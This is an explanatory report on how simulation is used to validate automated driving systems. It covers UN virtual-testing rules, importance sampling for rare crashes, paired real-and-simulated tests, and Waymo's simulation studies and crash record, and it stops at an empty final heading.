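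A single limit on error would not work well. An error of 0.3 metres hardly matters when the car stops 10 metres short of the vehicle ahead, but it is enough to turn a stop into a collision when the gap is 0.2 metres. The FDA's method for medical devices also avoids a single limit.

The sceptic is right about the rules as written. They require someone to measure and report the toolchain's accuracy, but the manufacturer proposes what accuracy is sufficient, and the authority decides whether to agree. This can work if authorities have staff who can tell a good validation from one that only looks thorough, and if they use their power to choose some of the track tests themselves. If the manufacturer chooses all the comparison runs, it could meet every documentation requirement with 40 easy cut-ins. The missed failures, *d* in the inequality for the cooling pump, would then be concentrated in the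 cases nobody compared.

Some regulators want approval to rely more on companies' processes. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and control changes. One aim was to avoid separate test procedures for each AI product and new approvals for each model update. Dropping those approvals would make updates faster, but authorities would lose an opportunity to ask for new paired tests.

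### Questions the UN left open in 2026

The World Forum is also considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules, including those for tyres and braking. France held a workshop on this on 7 May 2026 with up to 55 participants. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to base a general text on the new rules for automated driving and to keep virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing. They still had to agree on basic definitions, how to treat uncertainties and safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. France planned a second workshop for 25 September.

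Credibility levels would set how much evidence a toolchain needs for a given use. For the motorway car, a low level might be enough to choose which cut-ins to try on the track, since the track tests will provide the real evidence. A higher level might be necessary if simulation is the only evidence for some cut-ins. Without agreed levels, two authorities could require very different evidence about the same simulator. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies the regulation would have to accept an approval from the more lenient authority.

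The participants also had to settle how virtual testing should apply to parts that a supplier sells separately. The UK is considering whether authorities could approve an automated driving system on its own, so that several carmakers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. But a supplier may have validated its simulation toolchain with the brakes and tyres of one car, and the simulated stopping distances will be wrong for a heavier one. The UK's paper suggests that validation could still take place in the vehicle, and warns that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers.

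If few countries object, Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027, before the UN has adopted its guidance on interpreting the new rules. The World Forum will consider adopting the guidance, which covers test environments and safety cases among other subjects, in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October 2026. A group that will draft amendments is due to start work on 7 December, and its deadline for proposals is January 2029. A European Commission paper for that group lists subjects in virtual, track and road testing that need more work, including how to generate evidence for a safety case.

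### Neural and generative simulators

The physical simulators described so far calculate what a camera would see from the shape, colour and lighting of each object. Neural simulators learn from recordings how to produce the camera's view. Some reconstruct a recorded street so that the car can drive through it along a different path. Others generate new video, including traffic that no camera recorded.

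Manufacturers need such simulators more as driving systems become end-to-end, with a single AI model doing everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to steer and brake. The fast simulator that supplies a list of nearby vehicles cannot test an end-to-end system, which takes images as input. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN examine whether these systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

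The proposal concerns the system that drives the car. The published summary of the UN's work list for the next phase includes end-to-end driving systems but has no separate item for neural simulators. The group's mandate requires technology-neutral rules, so a neural simulator has to meet the same credibility requirements as any other simulator. Sandhu and colleagues note that the new rules assume a driving system will not learn while it drives. That assumption does not limit how developers train a simulator before the tests.

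Some of the requirements are hard to apply to a learned model. An engineer can estimate the numerical error in a braking model by halving the time step, but there is no equivalent check for whether a network draws a pedestrian correctly. Listing the assumptions is also harder, because many are implicit in the training data. If most of the recordings come from sunny places, the network may draw pedestrians at night with too much contrast, and its developers may not know.

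Validation is easier to adapt. The manufacturer can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and compare how the driving software responds to the real and synthetic images. Suppose the software detects pedestrians in 950 of 1,000 real images and in 950 of the matching synthetic ones. The rates are identical, but the manufacturer also has to check whether the software missed pedestrians in the same 50 scenes. If 30 of the misses occurred only in the real images, the simulator did not reproduce more than half of the real failures. This check works only for recorded scenes, because a generated scene with no real counterpart has nothing to be compared with.

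ISO's new standard may need to change for neural simulators too. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated-driving company that contributed to the standard, welcomed it but told Highways News he hoped it would cover "the latest advances in simulation methods". Until it does, a manufacturer that relies on a neural simulator will have to work out with the approval authority what counts as enough evidence.

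## Estimating rare crashes from accelerated simulation

Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so they are also rare in a simulator that imitates it accurately. A manufacturer that wants to estimate a crash rate, and not only show that its car copes with chosen cut-ins, therefore needs about as much driving in simulation as on the road. Researchers have reduced the amount needed by making simulated traffic far more dangerous than real traffic and correcting the result afterwards. The correction can remove the effect of the added danger, but not errors caused by mistakes in the model of ordinary traffic.

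### The cost of waiting

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher. Any death during the test would increase the required distance.

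| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to reach the first figure on deaths and about 500 years to reach the last. Even after 500 years, the test would still have a one in five chance of missing a real 20% improvement.

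These figures assume no prior knowledge about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody builds such a car without precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence its makers already had. It still finds that strong claims are hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

Plain simulation needs just as many events. If a car crashes in a proportion *p* of runs, then *n* runs produce about *np* crashes, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore

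√(*np*) / *np* = 1 / √(*np*)

Estimating the crash rate with an error of 10% requires 100 simulated crashes. If the car crashes once in a million runs, 100 crashes would take 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing each, those runs would take one processor 32 years or 1,000 processors 12 days, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them for each new version of the software.

### Importance sampling

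Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then counts each resulting crash as less than one. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of a situation *x*, and *C*(*x*) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *C*(*x*) over all situations. If the test draws situations with different probabilities *q*(*x*), multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

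crash rate = Σ *P*(*x*) *C*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *C*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average result of a test that draws *x* from *q* and counts each crash with weight *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

Take the motorway car again, and suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is hard, meaning very close and sudden. The car crashes in 1% of hard cut-ins and never in the others, so its crash rate is one per million cut-ins. The engineers now make half of the simulated cut-ins hard. The weight of a hard one is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are hard and 100 end in a crash, so the estimate is

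100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 in a million

With 100 crashes, the relative error is 10%. Plain simulation would have needed 5,000 times as many runs.

The method can also fail badly. If the car has a second fault that causes a crash in one ordinary cut-in in a million, the true crash rate is about 2 in a million. Ordinary cut-ins make up 99.99% of real traffic but only half of the test, so each has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a hard one. In 99 studies out of 100, the 10,000 ordinary runs will include no crash, and the engineers will report a rate of 1 in a million with an error of 10%, half the true rate. In the remaining study, a single crash with a weight of 2 will add 100 in a million to the estimate, making it about 50 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many studies, but a manufacturer runs only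 one, and its results will usually show no sign of the second fault.

Long drives make this worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. If a simulator swaps probabilities of one third and two thirds at 20 decisions, the weights range from about one millionth to one million. A practical method therefore has to change only a few well-chosen decisions.

Subset simulation avoids weights by approaching the crash in stages. The engineers run 1,000 cut-ins and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps between the vehicles. They make small random changes to those, accepting only versions with gaps no larger than the largest among the 100, until they have a new set of 1,000. Then they repeat the selection. If each stage has a probability of one tenth, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event after about 5,500 runs, though with an error larger than 10%. The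 method depends on crashes being reachable through progressively smaller gaps. If the driving software freezes without warning when the gap is 30 metres, selecting for smaller gaps moves the runs away from the failure.

### Teaching simulated drivers when to be dangerous

The best-known application to driving is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They first built a model of ordinary traffic from two large collections of driving data recorded by the University of Michigan. They needed it because the standard driver models in their traffic simulator never crash. Ten times a second, the new model gives every simulated vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: changing lanes to the left or right, or braking or accelerating at one of 31 rates. The simulator then picks an action at random according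 to those probabilities.

To create danger, the simulation uses a formula to select the vehicle that most threatens the car under test and that vehicle's most threatening action. A neural network sets only the probability of that action. Every other vehicle drives naturally, so most decisions leave the weight unchanged. If a dangerous lane change has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001 when the lane change happens. When the vehicle stays in its lane, the weight rises by about 11%.

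Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. A run without a crash scored zero, and a run with a crash lost points in proportion to that run's weights. The average loss matches the quantity that determines the final estimate's error, so a better score means a more precise test. But a network that gathers its own training data can also improve its score by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to evaluate, which then disappear from its data. When Feng and colleagues let the network gather its own data, it underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by gathering the data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous action a 1% chance throughout.

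The word "dense" in the title refers to the network's training data. In most moments of a drive, nothing another vehicle does could soon cause a crash. In a preliminary experiment, the team discarded those moments, 99.3% of the total, and joined the remaining ones together. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

The team counted how many runs each method needed for the 90% confidence interval to fall within 30% of the estimated crash rate. Plain simulation reaches that precision after about 30 crashes.

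| Test | Plain runs needed | Accelerated runs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane road, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane road, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

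These counts exclude the simulation needed to train the network. But the team also used the trained network on a second simulated car without adjusting the network, and the speed-up was again about a thousandfold, so a test centre could train the network once and reuse it for many cars.

For the 400-metre road, the team checked the weighted crash rate against plain simulation. The simulated car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs in plain simulation and 3.2 times per thousand runs in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the second rate agreed with the first. The types of crash, the impact speeds and the distances in near misses also agreed. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but the 234 million plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the plain rate itself has an error of about 16%.

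On the test tracks, a real Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty road. It reported its position by radio to a simulator, which moved virtual vehicles around it and sent their positions back, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car's software planned its route as if the virtual vehicles were there, but collisions with them did no damage. The test included the car's steering and brakes, but not its ability to detect other vehicles, because the software received their positions by radio.

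The speed-ups on the tracks are also less impressive than they look, because even accelerated tests would have taken about 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, so the team used a simpler model. The 25 million plain tests imply a crash rate of about 1.2 per million tests on the motorway track, but that rate is for simplified traffic, and nobody could check it by driving 25 million laps.

### From recorded driving to recorded crashes

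The Michigan group later built a new simulator around these methods. *TeraSim* (2025) acknowledges that an accurate crash rate depends on traffic that represents real driving. Such traffic is hard to model from driving records alone because they contain few crashes. A model can reproduce everyday speeds and gaps between vehicles well, yet its simulated human drivers may still crash far too rarely or too often.

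*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error to the model. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the simulated mix of crashes matches real statistics. They calculate each adjustment by assuming that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so they at most halve or double a probability in each round before running the simulation again.

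The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) presents this as confirmation that the simulation is faithful. But the 2025 version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, set the error probabilities using five years of Michigan crash data from the same period. If the 2026 version did the same, the agreement shows that the model fits that data, and the model still needs to be tested on crashes it was not fitted to.

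The group then drove a newer version of Autoware around a simulated town for about 3,500 laps. It crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, or about once every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Plain simulation can measure crashes this frequent, so the result does not test the method on a car that rarely crashes. Even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of three, this version of Autoware would still have crashed far more often than a human driver, but the same error could decide whether a car about as safe as a human driver passes.

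The laps also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around a vehicle that was edging in, and then stayed stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of test scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers corrected the fault after the group reported it. The car also stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a vehicle that was facing a red light, because the car's predictions did not account for traffic signals.

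Liu and colleagues choose which vehicle to make dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash in the same position. They use a model of a human driver because they treat the car under test as a black box. This works if the car has trouble in the same situations as human drivers. A fault that no human driver shares, like the motorway car's second fault, may arise in situations the test rarely samples. The test could then miss it or record it as a single crash with a very large weight.

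### Searching for a failure

Some developers only want to know whether a dangerous failure exists and how it happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for such failures in ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft that comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X at the time and gave prototypes to a validation team, which tested them in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. ACAS X has since become the international standard meant to replace an older system, TCAS.

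The team defined a failure as a near collision, in which two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how the search worked. The simulator was too complicated to control directly, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the starting numbers for its random number generators, which determined all the chance events in the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots' responses. The algorithm treated a run without a near collision as worthless and scored every other run by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its steps. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to a near collision gets the highest score. For example, a path that needs one event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores higher than a path that needs two events with chances of 1 in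 100 each.

The team also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system, looking for encounters that only TCAS would handle. They passed the results to the developers, who could use them to improve the design. A list of likely failures is more useful here than a failure rate, because an engineer can't work out what to change from a rate.

A failure found this way proves that the simulated system can fail. The probability of its path is a lower limit on the failure rate, but usually a very weak one. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a trillion, the failure rate could be close to that, or a million similar paths could raise it to one in a million. A search that finds no failure proves even less, because the algorithm may have settled on one unpromising kind of encounter, or the failure may give no warning that would draw the search towards it. The rule of three does not apply,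 since the algorithm does not draw its runs at random.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of all possible situations is dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each one occurs. This needs no traffic model, and it can show that a software change has reduced the share. But the crash rate weights each dangerous situation by its probability, so a car with a smaller share could still crash more often than another if its dangerous situations are more common.

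Searching and estimating can also help each other. Once a search finds an unexpected kind of failure, engineers can adjust the importance sampling to draw it more often, which reduces the risk that a rare crash will have a huge weight.

### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights in importance sampling correct for the danger that the engineers added, but not for errors in *P*(*x*), the traffic model's estimate of how likely each situation is in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreeing on average with plain simulation in their traffic model. Because they built this model entirely from driving data, they also assume that its results represent safety on real roads.

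If the real rate of hard cut-ins is 3 in 10,000 but the traffic model's rate is 1 in 10,000, the motorway car's true crash rate is 3 in a million and the study's estimate will be 1 in a million. Increasing the number of runs from 20,000 to 2 million reduces the stated error from 10% to 1%, but the estimate is still a third of the true rate. Acceleration does not reduce *d* in the bound *p*_real ≤ *p*_sim + *d*. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of learned traffic models, notes that the rare events in many of them only partly reflect real traffic.

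Events that the model leaves out get a probability of zero. The 2023 study modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so a crash that happens only in heavy rain could never appear. In both Michigan studies, the driving software received the positions of other vehicles directly, so no crash could result from failing to see one. Liu and colleagues name this as one of two main gaps between their simulation and reality. The other is how realistically the simulated humans behave.

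An experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, shows how much the treatment of rare behaviour can matter. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the expected size of the error. They then compared two curves for how the actual errors are distributed. One was the usual bell curve. In the other, the chance of an error larger than *s* times its expected size is

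(1 + *s* / *a*)^(1/*k*)

where *a* is positive and *k* is negative. They call this a shifted power law, and it falls much more slowly than a bell curve. With *a* = 5 and *k* = −0.21, typical values in the study, the chance of an error above five times the expected size is about 1 in 27. The bell curve puts it at 1 in 1.7 million.

They ran traffic simulations that drew the errors from each curve. With the bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where real drivers would have had about 70. With the power law, the simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, while real drivers have about 2. The team did not adjust the model to match crash statistics, so this is a better test of prediction than the Michigan comparison.

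There are two reasons for caution. First, part of the difference comes from the width of the curves. The power law with these values has a standard deviation of about 2.2 times the expected error, so the network was probably too confident. A wider bell curve would have come much closer at five times the expected size, though it would still fall far too fast further out. Second, the team found no significant difference between 3.1 and 2, but the test result they report is what one would expect from only about five simulated crashes. With so few, the test would have missed even fairly large errors.

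### More data and a range of models

One reply to this weakness is to collect more data on rare behaviour, but this takes a large amount of data. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset to set up their cut-in tests. If one in 10,000 cut-ins is hard, the set should contain about one hard cut-in. If the true share is three times as high, it should contain three or four, but there is about a one in seven chance that it contains one or none. Estimating the share to within 10% would take about a million recorded cut-ins.

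Crash records are another source of data, since they describe the events that driving records lack. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current simulated scene and uses them to guide how the other vehicles behave. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic. But crash records can't show how often a situation arises and ends safely, which is also needed to estimate a crash rate.

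A manufacturer can also report a range instead of a single number. With importance sampling, this takes little extra computation, because a different traffic model changes the weights but not the runs. In the example with 100 crashes, the engineers can change the share of hard cut-ins from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0006 instead of 0.0002, and the estimate rises from 1 to 3 in a million. If the driving data are compatible with both shares, the manufacturer should report a range of 1 to 3 in a million. An approval authority can then see that more traffic data might narrow the range but more runs will not. The range covers only the traffic models the engineers considered, and an event missing from all of them is still treated as having zero probability.

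### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

The third reply is to correct the simulated result with real tests. Badithela and colleagues did this for their robot arm using prediction-powered inference. Control variates, an older method, works the same way but also adjusts how much weight the simulator gets.

Let *F* be the real result of a test and *G* the simulated result of the same test. The engineers have *n* paired tests and so many extra simulated ones that they know the simulator's average almost exactly. Their estimate is

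average of (*F* − *βG*) over the paired tests + *β* × overall average of *G*

The two terms containing *G* cancel on average, so the estimate is right for any fixed *β*, however biased the simulator is. Its variance is

[Var(*F*) − 2*β* Cov(*F*, *G*) + *β*² Var(*G*)] / *n*

This is smallest when *β* = Cov(*F*, *G*) / Var(*G*). Putting that value back in gives

(1 − *ρ*²) × Var(*F*) / *n*

where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. Real tests alone have a variance of Var(*F*) / *n*, so the simulator multiplies it by 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.19, which is worth about five times as many real tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.75, which is worth only a third more. Basic prediction-powered inference fixes *β* at 1, and with an unrelated simulator that makes the estimate worse than real tests alone, because it adds the simulator's variance.

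*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested control variates on real driving and on a four-legged robot. With only *k* extra simulated tests, the factor becomes 1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*).

| What they estimated | Paired tests | Extra simulated tests | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's closest distance to another vehicle, at junctions | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| The same, on curvy roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
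| How closely a four-legged robot follows speed commands | 200 | 400 | 0.3% |

At junctions, the correlation between the real drives and a neural simulator's reconstructions of them was 0.995. Getting the same result from real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. With a correlation that high, more simulated drives could have reduced the variance by up to 99%.

For the robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues used some of the paired tests to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the estimate's variance fell by only 6% overall because the tests used for training could not also count towards the estimate.

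With few tests, the variance formula alone does not give a guaranteed interval. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates robots that handle objects, builds one by calculating separate intervals for the correction and the simulator's average and adding them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted chance of error to the correction because paired tests are scarce.

### Why rare crashes have no measurable correlation

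All of these experiments estimate averages of quantities that vary from test to test. A crash is a yes-or-no result that is almost always no. Suppose that the real car and the simulated one each crash in a proportion *p* of runs, and that the simulator reproduces a share *s* of the real crashes in the matching run. Then

*ρ* = (*sp* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²) ≈ *s*

when *p* is small. For rare crashes, the correlation is simply the share of real crashes that the simulator also produces. To measure it, the engineers need real crashes. At one crash per million runs, 3,000 paired tests will almost certainly contain none, and the correlation is then undefined. Ten real crashes would take about 10 million paired runs. And if the correlation did turn out to be 0.9, estimating the crash rate to within 10% would still take 19 million real runs instead of 100 million.

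Engineers can instead use a continuous measure, such as the closest distance, which gives information in every run. But a simulator that predicts ordinary distances well may be wrong about the last metre before a collision, where tyres slip and the software makes emergency decisions. Knowing the average distance precisely also gives little information about how often the distance reaches zero. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers only average performance, and they leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

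Running the paired tests where crashes are common is more promising. In hard cut-ins, the motorway car crashes once in 100 runs, so 1,000 runs on a test track would produce about ten crashes, enough for a rough estimate of the correlation. Such tests need not endanger anyone. Liu and colleagues did ten trial runs with a Tesla, using a dummy car and a dummy child mounted on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. Estimating the crash chance in hard cut-ins to within 10% would take about 9,900 track runs without a simulator, but only about 1,900 with plenty of simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9.

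That would be expensive but possible. Multiplying the result by the share of hard cut-ins in real traffic gives their contribution to the crash rate. That share still has to come from traffic records, which could reintroduce the threefold error. The calculation also leaves out crashes in ordinary cut-ins, which the track team did not test.

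## Simulation and road record compared: Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published both simulation studies and the crash record of a large fleet. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can only partly check how well the simulations predicted what happened on the road, because Waymo has replaced its software several times since the two main studies, from 2021 and 2022, and neither study included a predicted crash rate.

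Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor driving could by itself support a confident decision that its cars were ready.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes. The team, all Waymo employees, identified 107 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records and crashes outside the software's operating domain, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed the remaining 72 from police reports, photographs and other records.

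The team then replaced one human driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react.

A simulated car that obeys the speed limit would reach a junction later than a speeding human and might avoid the crash by luck. The team therefore adjusted the car's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. In the simulation, the other road user never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. The team ran each case five times and reported the worst outcome.

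The software avoided all 52 crashes when it drove the car that had initiated them. When it drove the responding car, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. In one of those four, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 miles an hour, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%. The other three were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators follows largely from the software's design. Many of the original drivers had run red lights or drifted out of their lane, and the software does neither when it works as intended. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that these cases cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. The responder cases are more informative, but the software only narrowly avoided some of the crashes at junctions. The simulation assumed average sensor performance and left out most of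 the surrounding traffic because police reports rarely describe it.

A test is usually harder if the other driver never reacts, since real drivers often brake before a crash. In other tests, the same assumption would create false crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what Waymo's software would have done if a test driver had not taken over. If the software stopped where the test driver had kept going, the recorded car behind would drive straight through the simulated one, so Waymo also simulated how that car's driver would react. In 6.1 million miles during 2019, Waymo counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. Well over half of these contacts were therefore simulated, and some of the results depended on a model of human reactions.

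### Comparison with an attentive driver

The Chandler drivers were a weak standard, because police reported that many of them were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and says that no human drives this consistently. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger develops. Before the danger appears, the model travels at the same speed as the software, so the comparison covers only the emergency response.

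Only 16 of the Chandler simulations required an emergency response from the software:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software did better than the model in every case. But all 16 simulations ran on the same simulator, so an error in how it represents braking or sensing could affect all of them.

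For its decisions about driverless service, Waymo used a much larger set of scenarios, numbering in the thousands according to Scanlon and colleagues (2021). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how these tests work. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising. Waymo built most of the scenarios from sensor recordings made on a test track, sometimes changing the other vehicle's speed or position to make the situation more dangerous. To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the attentive-driver model, both overall and within each group of similar scenarios. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate.

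Waymo checked this simulator with paired tests. Before each new driverless service, it repeated about 70 simulated scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, meaning it had not braked too early.

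These criteria guard against a simulator that is generally too optimistic, but they compare totals, which can hide missed failures. If the car hit dummies in five scenarios on the track and in six different ones in simulation, the simulator would pass, although *d* would be 5 in 70, or 7%. The paired tests also provide no evidence about collisions with other cars, which would be too dangerous to stage this way.

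### A simulator that generates the scene

In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate scenes that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained that model further to produce the output of its cars' sensors, including camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses). The announcement does not mention radar, which the cars also carry.

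Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. In addition, the model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

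Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded street start to break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the missing surfaces. The World Model fills them in, and it can also generate scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road.

Waymo has shown many examples but published no accuracy figures with them. The Decoder, a news site, noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The company may have tested the model internally, but outsiders can judge it only by how the examples look.

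A simulated scene can look realistic and still contain errors that affect the driving software. Suppose the generated lidar data put a stopped lorry 42 metres away when a real sensor would have measured 40. A viewer would not notice, but the software would overestimate the room to stop by 2 metres. Scenes converted from real dashcam footage have this problem too, because a dashcam has no lidar and the model has to infer every distance.

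A simulated scene can also look convincing while its vehicles move unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compared generated crashes with real ones. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, while the vehicles generated by two rival methods mostly accelerated into it. Testing a car against those vehicles would prepare it for behavior unlike that of human drivers.

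A direct test would use two Waymo cars driving down the same street together. Engineers would give the model one car's recording, have it generate what the other car saw, and compare the output with that car's real data. They would then check whether the driving software reacts the same way to the generated and real data. This would test how well the model fills in surfaces the first car didn't see, but not how well it simulates a tornado. For scenes with no real counterpart, the model is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the software drives into simulated floodwater, engineers have something to investigate, but if it stops, they still don't know how it would respond to a real flood.

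### The road record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where its cars have driven 271.3 million driverless miles: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault and injuries to anyone involved.

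The human figure comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. Waymo adjusts it in three main ways:

- It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
- It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people are thought not to report to the police.

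The reduction is still large without the last adjustment. If every human injury crash had been reported, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Chance adds less uncertainty, since with about 180 crashes the statistical range for the adjusted reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

The choice of benchmark has more effect on the results for single cities. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), yet the reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90% against 71%) because the benchmark for human drivers is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix.

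Crashes that cause serious injury or death are much rarer. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had, which works out to about three instead of nearly 60. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to reach a statistically significant result for deaths alone. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five. Waymo therefore also cites the Chandler simulations when it discusses deaths, so its argument depends on the simulator most for the most serious outcome.

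### Outside checks and criticism

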